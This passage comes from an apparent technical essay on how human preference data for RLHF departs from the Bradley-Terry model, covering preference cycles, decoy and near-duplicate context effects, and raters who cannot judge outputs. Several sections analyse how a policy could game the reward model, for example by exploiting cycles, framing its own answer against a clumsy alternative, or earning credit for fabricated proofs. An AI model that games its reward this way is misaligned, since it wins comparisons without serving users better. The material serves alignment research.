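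$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

Regenwetter and his co-authors found that data from many of the studies designed to elicit intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor reached a different view in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, after reviewing six replications of Tversky's task and fitting a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fitted most participants very well, and many of them predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity.

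This dispute matters less for reward models, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit a violation of weak stochastic transitivity, whether the rater's preferences are circular or merely changeable. But the inequality limits how strong a cycle can be. If every choice follows some ranking, the three win rates in a cycle of three responses cannot all exceed two thirds. A cycle of three 75% majorities would therefore need raters with circular preferences. Longer cycles can have larger majorities even when every choice follows a ranking. Suppose ten equal groups of raters rank ten responses in the same circular order, but each group starts from a different response. Raters then prefer each response to the next one in the circle 90% of the time.

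Tversky chose his gambles to provoke cycles, so these experiments show that people's choices can form cycles, but not how often they do when people compare texts.

### Cycles in majorities

Cycles arise more easily when several people's preferences are pooled. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair is tied, a score that ranks every pair as the majority does exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This applies to any score, with or without the logistic curve. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. For a panel of at least three raters and $n$ responses,

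$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

If three raters each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty responses can be split into 10 separate triples, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{10}$, about 56%. With 300 responses and 100 triples, that chance falls to 0.3%, but the expected share of triples that form cycles is still one in 18. The theorem therefore supports the claim that cycles exist somewhere among the possible responses, which were already astronomically many for early language models. It gives no reason to think that a stronger policy encounters cycles more often.

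The result also depends on how raters form their rankings. Liu and colleagues first prove it under "impartial culture", the voting-theory assumption that every ranking is equally likely. They then extend it to the Luce model, which gives each response $y$ a positive weight $\lambda_y$. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the others.

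Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y+\lambda_{y'})$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with score $r(y)=\log\lambda_y$, so the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. Cycles can still appear in a small panel because its majorities can differ by chance from the population's. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a majority of three random raters agrees with the population 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters does so about 98% of the time. With unlimited raters these cycles would disappear, so they are a form of estimation error if the developer wants to learn the population's preferences. They count as misspecification only if the developer wants to follow this particular panel.

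Under impartial culture, larger panels don't remove the cycles, because the population is evenly split on every pair and chance always decides the majority. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, treat impartial culture as the worst case. For three options and very many voters, any departure from it makes cycles less likely, unless the population's own majorities are cyclic.

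Some populations have cyclic majorities, as in the example with three types of rater from Munos and colleagues. The theorem does not establish how common such majorities are among people who judge language models, which is an empirical question.

### Whether closeness produces cycles

Suppose A is better than B by $g$ points and B is better than C by $g$ points. A cyclic part of size $c$ pushes each choice around the loop in the same direction. The log odds are then

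$$M(A,B)=M(B,C)=g+c,\qquad M(C,A)=c-2g.$$

Majorities form a cycle only if all three are positive, which requires $c>2g$.

| Quality gap $g$ | Cyclic part $c$ | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 79% | 79% | 15% | No |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 60% | 60% | 52% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 53% | 53% | 49% | No |

The first two rows illustrate the main argument, that if the cyclic part stays the same while quality gaps shrink, it eventually outweighs them. The resulting cycle is weak, though, with majorities of only about 60% and 52%.

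In the last row, the responses are even closer but the cycle has gone, because the cyclic part shrank faster than the quality gap. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, give a reason to expect this. They find that similar competitors of any kind approach a perfect hierarchy when the outcome depends smoothly on their traits. Over short distances, a smooth function is nearly linear, and the linear part gives each competitor a score. Halving the distance between competitors halves the differences in score. Cycles can come only from the remaining curvature, which falls to a quarter. Likewise, $g$ halves and $c$ falls to a quarter between the second and third rows of the table.

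This may not protect language models, for two reasons. First, Tversky's rule is not smooth, because raters ignore differences in accuracy below a threshold and count those above it. Second, quality is almost flat near a peak, so quality gaps there also shrink with the square of the distance, and the cyclic part may shrink no faster than they do. Training pushes policies towards such peaks. Cebra and Strang analyse a similar case, in which a population concentrated at an equilibrium can sustain some cycling.

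### What Xu and colleagues measured

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether closeness produces cycles in judgements of language-model outputs. They used 20 models' responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. They had either GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the responses in pairs, in both orders, and averaged the probabilities it gave each response across the two orders.

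For any three models, they report the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences violate transitivity. That percentage counts slight and severe violations equally, so they also measure severity. They use the Bradley-Terry model to predict each pair's win rate from the other two, then calculate the divergence between the predicted and observed rates. They picked one set of three models for each combination of wide and narrow performance gaps.

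| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | Non-transitive, GPT-4-Turbo | Degree, GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% |
| Wide | Narrow | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% |
| Narrow | Wide | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% |
| Narrow | Narrow | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, transitivity violations were about twice as common when all three models were close as when they were far apart. Both measures were also highest near zero gap when Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on triplets from all 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity at about the same rate whatever the gap, not far below the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons.

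The pattern for GPT-4-Turbo fits the second step of the argument, but the cyclic part need not grow to produce it. A constant $c$ would produce it too, because the same shift in the log odds changes win rates more when gaps are narrow, which raises both measures.

The experiment also varied how close the models were in quality, rather than how good they were. The closest set consisted of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4o, a stronger model, appeared only in sets with a wide gap. The results might differ for comparisons among several excellent responses.

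The order of the responses caused some of the violations. Violations were much more common on instructions where reversing the order changed at least one of the judge's preferences, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but made violations more frequent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria shift when responses are similar in quality.

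Averaged over all instructions, the judge's preferences between models contained no cycles, and the clearest departure from Bradley-Terry was small. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The cycles on individual instructions apparently did not all run in the same direction, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit with one general style, although it could still learn different tricks for different kinds of prompt.

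This test would be hard to repeat by counting cycles in ordinary human preference data, where each pair usually has one label. Even raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce circular labels in 13% of triples when $g=1$ and in 25% when $g=0.1$, because close choices are less predictable. Okahara and colleagues also warn that the number of circular triples need not rise as preferences move further from transitivity.

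### Why cycles fade at the top in games

Research on games, however, suggests that cycling decreases among the strongest players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in a game of skill form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest strategies, because there are many ways to be mediocre, each with its own weaknesses, but few ways to be excellent. They found this shape in all nine real-world games they examined.

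Their strategies came from AI players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion games between humans. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, worked out which band beat which on average, and counted the cycles of three bands. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became rarer towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi (Chinese chess).

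The chess result may understate cycles among the strongest players, which are the cycles that matter here. When no games existed between two rating bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result from the Elo formula, which is a form of the Bradley-Terry model and cannot contain cycles. Missing match-ups are probably most common among very high and very low ratings, where players are few. Each band also mixes many styles of play, so cycles between styles can cancel out.

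Even if the pattern is real, chess differs from comparisons of text because players take turns and see the whole board. A perfect strategy therefore exists that never does worse than the game's theoretical result, and perfect strategies cannot beat one another in a cycle. A response to a prompt cannot react to its rival, so comparing two finished responses is more like rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. There may be no response that a majority prefers to all the rest.

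Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, such a response is unlikely to exist. The probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a panel of three raters, and nearly as fast as $1/n$ with a large panel. This result has the same limits as their theorem on cycles, because it assumes that a fixed panel decides by majority and that no response is far better than the others. But it does show that cycles can persist among the best responses, whereas in chess they disappear under perfect play.

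The analogy with games works best for tasks with a right answer that raters can recognise. If one proof is correct and the others are wrong, competent raters prefer the correct one to all the others. The analogy works less well for advice, essays or sensitive conversations, where excellent responses can differ in tone, caution and detail, and raters weigh these qualities differently. As policies get stronger, preference cycles could therefore become rarer in mathematics and more common in open-ended writing.

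### How a policy could gain from a cycle

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a preference cycle, so a policy cannot exploit one there. A policy that moved from response A to B to C and back to A would end with the score it started with. It can gain only from the way developers turn cyclic preferences into a training target.

The fit may give too high a score to some response in the cycle. In the mild cycle from the table, with $g=0.1$ and $c=0.3$, the fit almost exactly recovers the quality gaps and ranks A first if raters compare all three pairs equally often. If they compare C with A eight times as often as they compare either with B, the fit puts C about 0.05 points above A, with B halfway between them, although A is 0.2 points better than C.

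Whether this small mistake matters depends on optimisation strength. Suppose the reference policy writes each response a third of the time.

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of C in the trained policy's output | 34% | 91% |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 50% | 48% |
| Win rate against a policy that always writes B | 50% | 41% |

Training barely changes the policy under a strong KL penalty, but under a weak one the policy writes C nearly all the time, and raters slightly prefer what it wrote before training. Stronger optimisation therefore makes this cycle more harmful, but the harm is limited. A policy that always wrote C would still win 40% of comparisons with B and 48% with the reference policy. The strength of the cycle sets that limit, so further optimisation cannot raise it unless the policy reaches responses with a larger cyclic part.

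A policy can also gain from a cycle when developers reward it for beating a fixed baseline. In the earlier 75% cycle, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy trained to beat B learns to write A. It wins 75% of the time against B but loses 75% of the time to C. If the baseline were C, the policy would learn to write B instead. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affects model rankings in practice. They ranked their 20 models by win rate against each of the 20, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings with different baselines agreed on the positions of 61% of models. Models of nearly equal quality would swap places fairly easily even without cycles, so cycles may not explain all of these differences.

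Their remedy was to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. After correction for the judge's preference for long answers, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent the cycles, but fitting it to balanced comparisons is safer than comparing each model with the same single opponent.

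Repeated data collection can also move a policy around the cycle. Suppose a policy in the 75% cycle mostly writes A, and developers collect new comparisons of its responses. Nearly all of these involve A, which beats B but loses to C, so the new fit ranks C first and training moves the policy to C. In the next round, nearly all comparisons involve C, which loses to B, so the policy moves to B. The third round returns it to A, even though raters prefer each new version to the previous one up to 75% of the time.

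This can happen only if optimisation is strong enough to make the policy nearly abandon its earlier responses. Under a strong penalty, the policy keeps writing all three responses, raters keep comparing them, and the responses' scores stay close together. Keeping old comparisons in the dataset has a similar effect. Sanjaya and colleagues simulated a related process with their chess data. They kept a pool of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. Training converged when the pool held at least 50 strategies, about the size of the largest groups that cycled among themselves. A developer who compares each new policy with many earlier ones, not just the latest, gets similar protection.

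### Whether cycles among near-equals matter

The obvious objection is that this does little harm, because cycles need responses of similar quality, so a policy that settles on the wrong one hasn't lost much. In the mild cycle, the best and worst responses are only 0.2 points apart, which on its own would mean a 55% preference for the better one. Some cycles also don't affect the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. With equal comparison weights, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the fourth response first, so a policy that maximises the score avoids the cycle.

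The reply is convincing when the responses differ only in matters of taste. It is weaker when raters' overall preferences are balanced but the responses differ in something important. Consider three answers to a question about the dose of a medicine:

- A gives the correct dose and is fairly clear, but it is curt.
- B is the clearest and fairly warm, but the dose is wrong.
- C is the warmest and gives the correct dose, but it omits a warning and is poorly organised.

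Suppose raters compare three answers to a dosing question and pick whichever is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and warmth. They prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, so the answers are equally popular overall. But the answers differ greatly in safety, and B gives the wrong dose. If most comparisons are between A and B, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, and strong optimisation teaches the policy to give the wrong dose.

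The raters are partly at fault here, because they treat accuracy as no more important than warmth. A general preference model would reproduce that judgement, and the mixed policy that Munos and colleagues propose would give the wrong dose a third of the time. The Bradley-Terry policy would give it always or never, depending on which pairs raters saw. Over many such prompts, the two approaches could do equally badly. The Bradley-Terry policy does worse only if the comparison distribution consistently favours the dangerous answers, for instance because policies seldom produce answers like C.

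Small differences can also add up. Suppose there are five versions of a response, each slightly warmer and slightly less accurate than the last. Raters notice the added warmth but not the lost accuracy, so 60% prefer each version to the one before it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs adds up the four steps and predicts that 84% of raters prefer the fifth version to the first. If raters compared the fifth and first directly, they might notice the accumulated errors and choose the first. This is Tversky's pattern, with accuracy in place of the odds of winning.

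If developers retrain a policy after every small change, it could follow such a chain to its end, with each new version beating the one before. Stronger optimisation would take the policy further along the chain before anyone compared the two ends. Comparing the latest policy with much older versions would reveal the reversal. Without those comparisons, even a general preference model would have no data showing the reversal, so much of the damage would come from the missing comparisons and only part of it from the Bradley-Terry model.

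## Whether policies can exploit context effects in comparisons

In a context effect, something outside two responses changes the preference between them. This violates the Bradley-Terry model in a different way from cycles, which can form even when each preference between two responses stays fixed. If a policy could control the context, it could win more comparisons without writing better answers. But most well-known context effects need at least three options, and raters in standard RLHF usually choose between two.

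### Four effects in one example

An example from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) can illustrate the main effects. A hospital wants to hire a nurse and values two kinds of experience equally. Candidate A has three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care. Candidate B has six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care.

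| Effect | What changes | Usual result | Possible with two options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, or decoy | C joins with 2 and 5 years, worse than A on both counts but worse than B on only one | A gains on B | No |
| Compromise | C joins with 1 and 8 years, which makes A the middle option | A gains on B | No |
| Similarity | C joins with almost the same record as A | C takes more support from A than from B | No |
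| Order | The list starts with A instead of B | A gains or loses because of its position | Yes |

Raters who see only two responses can still be inconsistent in a way that depends on the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, a neural network for modelling choices, use a decomposition that separates this from the effects of a third option. They write the appeal of a response $y$ within a set $S$ as

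$$u(y,S) = v(y) + \sum_{z} v(y;z) + \sum_{z,z'} v(y;z,z') + \dots,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are other responses in the set. The first term is the response's own appeal, the next sum holds the influence of each other response, and the one after that holds the joint influence of two others. When the set contains only $y$ and $y'$, the log odds of choosing $y$ are

$$v(y) - v(y') + v(y;y') - v(y';y).$$

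The last two terms can differ from pair to pair. A rater might weigh accuracy heavily when one response contains an obvious error and otherwise go by tone. Such terms can also produce cycles like Tversky's. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, a general preference model can represent these terms.

A third response C adds $v(A;C) - v(B;C)$ to the log odds of A over B. This term is positive if C is a decoy for A and negative if C resembles A. The compromise effect appears in the next sum, because an option is in the middle only relative to two extremes. A general preference model that receives only A and B as inputs can't represent any of these effects. Zhang and colleagues' network can, because it takes the whole set as input, but it is designed to ignore the order of the options.

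Order is the only effect in the table that can arise in an ordinary comparison of two responses, and it does little harm if developers randomise it. Suppose raters add one point to the log odds of whichever response comes first. Averaged over both orders, a response with a one-point lead wins 69% of the time instead of 73%, and one with a two-point lead wins 84% instead of 88%. In log odds, these averages are 0.80 and 1.67. Since the second is nearly double the first, a single score per response can fit both almost perfectly. The bias brings the scores closer together but doesn't change the ranking. A policy also can't control where its response appears.

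A third response can still affect how someone compares two others when raters see several responses at once, as InstructGPT's raters did. A rater might also remember a response from an earlier pair.

### Why near-duplicates break the assumption

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats similarity between options as the main problem. Its version of the red and blue buses example is a model that guesses a person's favourite pet, when half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. When "feline" joins "dog" and "cat" as an option, cat lovers split between the two synonyms and "dog" keeps its half, but a preference model that scores all three equally predicts a third for each. Xu, Dong and colleagues argue that text is especially prone to this problem because almost any message has others that mean the same. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse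 Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same point about chatbots, whose responses are often much more alike than two restaurants are.

For choices among several responses, the Bradley-Terry model extends to

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z\in S} e^{r(z)}},$$

which gives the usual formula when $S$ has two members. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and each rater is indifferent between answers of the same kind. Raters pick the best of three responses, two of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The popular responses split their supporters and get 30% each, while the unpopular one gets 40%. To match these shares, the fit must score the unpopular response $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29 points, higher. With one response of each kind, the popular one wins 60% of the time and the fit scores it about 0.41 points higher, which is correct.

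In this example, pairwise preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Any popular answer beats any unpopular one 60% of the time, and two answers of the same kind each win half the time. A general preference model fitted to pairs would therefore do no better than a model that gives each answer a single score. Bradley-Terry is misspecified here only for choices among three or more answers.

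Xu, Dong and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the reference policy's output that is of the popular kind, and let raters pick the best of $n$ responses drawn from that policy. With unlimited data, training makes the policy write only the unpopular kind if the majority for the popular kind is smaller than

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta^n-(1-\zeta)^n}.$$

| Responses per choice | Majority needed if 80% of output is popular | Majority needed if 95% of output is popular |
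|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 66% | 73% |
| 9 | 77% | 86% |

When raters choose among more than two responses, a policy that already writes mostly what people want is more likely to be trained away from it, because its good responses split the votes. Better policies could therefore make misspecification more harmful without doing anything clever. New data would tend to reverse the effect, because once the policy writes mostly unpopular answers, those answers split their votes and the next fit favours the popular kind.

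### Which methods go wrong

The damage depends on the training method and the form of the data. Standard RLHF gets the wrong answer only when raters choose among three or more responses. So does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. In simulations with a 60% majority and a reference policy that wrote the popular kind of answer 80% of the time, both methods learned to write popular answers when trained on pairs and unpopular ones when trained on larger sets.

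Two other methods can fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning aims for a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences, and it uses the log probability of each response as its score. If 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer, training pushes each answer of that kind toward being 1.5 times as likely as each answer of the other kind. With 10 popular answers and $m$ unpopular ones, the popular kind gets $15/(15+m)$ of the output. That is the intended 60% when $m$ is 10, but only 13% when $m$ is 100 and 1.5% when $m$ is 1,000. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which pushes the probability of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, has a similar flaw.

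Xu, Dong and colleagues expect these two methods to favour long answers, since an idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent phrasings than one that takes ten. A stronger policy might make the bias worse because it can produce more phrasings. But the comparisons still fit a single score, so the problem is treating the probability of one exact wording as a measure of how much people like it.

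Xu, Dong and colleagues also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the rater, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After training on 800 sets of four, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is because the one short answer in each set wins 30% of the time, while the three informative answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. To fit those rates, the model must score the short answer about 0.25 points above each informative one.

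Xu, Dong and colleagues used simulated raters and deliberately lopsided sets in their experiment. They report results for only one prompt but say that others gave similar results. They did not train a policy on the faulty scores, and they say that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the usual combination of pairwise data and a reward model.

They suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but whether this helps depends on how the conversion is done. In the example with two popular responses and one unpopular one, suppose developers record the chosen response as beating each of the others. The unpopular kind then wins 57% of the recorded comparisons between kinds, and the error is exactly as large as before. If raters instead rank all three responses, as InstructGPT's raters did, the popular kind wins 60% and the fit is correct. A full ranking records that supporters of the popular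 kind prefer both of its responses to the third, which a single choice does not.

### When an added option changes the fit but not the raters

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but for a different reason. Three of five people prefer blue to red, so a reward model trained on their choices scores blue higher. When green is added, the two red supporters rank the colours red, green, blue, and the three blue supporters rank them blue, red, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but red now has the highest Borda score because it wins seven of its ten comparisons with the other colours, against six for blue and two for green.

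If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts red about 0.31 points above blue. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

The raters here show no context effect, since each person's choice between red and blue is the same with or without green. The fit changes because the distribution of comparisons changes. A general preference model would help in this case because it would still record that 60% prefer blue to red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training policies towards a maximal lottery, a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, counting the margin of each pairwise vote. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, approximates this lottery. In this example the maximal lottery is always blue, because blue beats both red and green.

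Near-duplicates can shift the fit in the same way, as the paraphrases did in the 75% cycle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes correcting for this by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours in the dataset. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, adding near-duplicates changed the ordinary reward model much more than the reweighted one.

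### Whether raters show these effects

Huber, Payne and Puto first documented the attraction effect in consumer research in 1982, but its strength outside simple experiments is uncertain. Valkanova and Yordanov note that two groups reported in 2014 that they had failed to replicate it. Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect is reliable when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Such experiments typically describe each option with a couple of attributes, so people can easily see when one option is worse than another on every count. Two long answers to a question rarely offer such a clear comparison. However, Valkanova and Yordanov also cite a 1999 study that found the effect when people judged job candidates from video, without numbers.

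Language models can show the effect too, which matters if they replace human raters. In the 2024 hiring study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between candidates for six jobs, with and without a decoy, and the experimenters averaged the results over all orders of presentation. The decoy raised the chance of choosing the candidate it favoured in every case except GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer. GPT-4 showed the larger effect on average, and it also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. A detailed warning about decoys did not reliably reduce the decoy effect. The order of the candidates also strongly influenced both models' choices.

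Earlier results were less consistent. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models' choices between products with different prices and quality ratings before and after instruction tuning. When the decoy favoured the more expensive product, tuning raised its effect in Mistral from 3 to 24 percentage points. In T5, tuning changed the effect from 2 points to minus 18, meaning the decoy made the tuned model less likely to choose the product it was supposed to favour.

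A much larger test from October 2026 found similarity effects but no attraction effect. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls. Each task was to classify a text, such as a customer's message to a bank. They measured the log odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label, then added a third label.

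Every kind of added label moved the odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 points, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation between identical calls. Even an unrelated label that got at most 0.1% of the probability moved the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 points. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and so moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 points on average, the opposite of what attraction predicts.

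Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct label's probability only from 66% to 64%. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), it should have fallen to about 49%. The typical shift grew with the length of the list and reached about one point with 255 options when the extra labels were unrelated to the task.

Rajput and colleagues tested similar labels, so their rejection of attraction doesn't cover the classic decoy, an option that is clearly worse on every attribute. They leave that test, and tests of preferences rather than classification, to future work. Their study does suggest a remedy, which is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label. When they did this with Jev, added options had almost no effect, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. A Bradley-Terry reward model also scores each response separately, so other responses can influence the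 choices it learns from, but not its scores once training is over.

Other responses can affect a judge's rating even when the judge is rating only one answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six language-model judges rated the same answers with and without seeing other agents' responses to the question. Seeing them raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so a policy would have to learn how a particular judge reacts in order to benefit.

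### Whether training rewards a policy for using them

A policy influences what raters compare when it writes both responses in a pair. In the colour example, green acts as a decoy in the fit, raising red's score relative to blue's, because everyone prefers red to green but two people in five prefer green to blue. A policy could raise an answer's score in the same way by writing many flawed versions of it, even if decoys didn't affect raters' choices. If it wrote red and blue equally often, green would have to make up more than a fifth of its output to put red ahead of blue.

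Standard training doesn't reward the policy for doing this. The reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning and scores each response separately. Green has the lowest score, so training makes it rarer. A policy that starts with equal shares of the three colours and trains with $\beta=1$ ends up with 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green. If raters then compare pairs of its new responses, blue has the highest Borda score again. Producing decoys would lower the policy's current reward, and the training objective doesn't count any benefit from influencing the next reward model.

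The same reasoning applies if a judge ranks several of the policy's responses side by side and the ranks serve as rewards. A weak response might make a similar, better one look good. But if the update credits each response only with its own rank, training discourages the weak response, however much it raised the other's rank.

A single response can supply its own context, however. It might describe a clumsy solution first so that the one it recommends looks better by contrast. Training does reward this, because the benefit goes to the response itself. If the trick adds nothing of value and raises the response's log odds by the same amount against every rival, the effect is rater error, like the fixed bonus for length. It causes misspecification only if it works better against some rivals than others, for example when a response warns against a method that only some rivals use.

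Language models are sensitive to framing. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as a special treat, as when it suggested practical use. But those cues were in the prompt, and a policy controls only its response.

None of the studies cited here shows a trained policy exploiting a context effect. Xu, Dong and colleagues' simulations come closest. In them, policies learned to write unpopular answers because similar popular ones split the vote. But the reference policy supplied the responses that raters compared, so the trained policies could not have caused the split. The same paper's experiment with real language models covers the reward model but not a policy trained on it, and the hiring and classification studies test how models choose, not what they learn to write.

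The risk would be greater if developers rewarded a whole set of responses together. Xu, Dong and colleagues mention products that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, whose choice then becomes training data. If the developer rewarded all the suggestions whenever the agent used one instead of writing a reply, a poor suggestion that made another look more attractive would share the reward. A stronger policy might then learn to include such suggestions.

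## What happens to comparisons when raters cannot judge the outputs

A rater who cannot follow either of two long proofs still has to pick one. Whether such choices violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions depends on how raters make them. Raters may guess, all rely on the same surface cue, use different cues for different pairs, or split into groups that each rely on a different cue.

### Four ways to choose without knowing

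If raters choose at random on every pair, each response wins half its comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fits that exactly by giving every response the same score. Training on those scores does not change the policy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score, which they attribute to the compression of complex human values into simple rewards. When raters are guessing, compression is not the cause, because a general preference model would also give each argument a 50% chance of being preferred.

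Pure guessing is probably rare. If raters guess nine times in ten and otherwise pick the more fluent response, that response wins 55% of the time and gets a Bradley-Terry score about 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training then multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the other response by about 7.

Guessing on some pairs but not others violates the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, but raters reliably notice only the larger difference between A and C. They might prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 55% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. The model predicts 60% for A over C from the first two rates. If the responses become so hard to judge that raters guess on all three pairs, the model fits again.

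Relying on one surface cue gives a very good fit. If every rater goes by fluency, written $f(y)$, and $k$ measures how reliably they notice it, then

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(k\,[f(y) - f(y')]\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with the score $r(y) = k f(y)$. The fit is perfect even if the most fluent responses are wrong, so the fault is rater error.

Cycles appear when the cue changes with the pair. Suppose raters cannot follow three proofs, but they can see how the proofs differ on the surface:

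| Proof | Formatting | Citations | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middling | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middling |
| C | Middling | Worst | Best |

If raters go by whichever feature differs most between two proofs, they may choose A over B for its formatting, B over C for its citations, and C over A for its tone, which is a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

Raters who split into camps can also produce a cycle over the same three proofs. Suppose a third of raters always judge by formatting, a third by citations and a third by tone. Each camp ranks the proofs consistently, but across all raters B beats A two times in three, C beats B two times in three, and A beats C two times in three. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one produced by pair-by-pair switching, and neither cycle depends on which proof is correct. With equal comparison weights, the Bradley-Terry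 fit gives all three proofs equal scores in both cases, so the reward model cannot distinguish between them.

### Why worse judgement can fit better

As tasks get harder, a group of raters may move from one of these conditions to another. Suppose they compare four responses: one correct and fluent, one correct but clumsy, one wrong but fluent, and one wrong and clumsy. Some raters can check the work. They prefer a correct response to a wrong one 95% of the time, and choose at random when both are correct or both are wrong. The other raters cannot check the work. They prefer a fluent response to a clumsy one 95% of the time, and choose at random when both are fluent or both are clumsy. Each group follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a gap of about three points between the responses it prefers and the others. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to their pooled choices, with all comparisons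 weighted equally, gives the following results.

| Raters who can check | Prefer correct but clumsy to wrong but fluent | Fitted lead of correct but clumsy over wrong but fluent | Fitted rate for correct and fluent over wrong and clumsy (true rate 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 75% | 73% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 90% |
| 25% | 27% | −1.1 | 91% |
| 0% | 5% | −3.0 | 95% |

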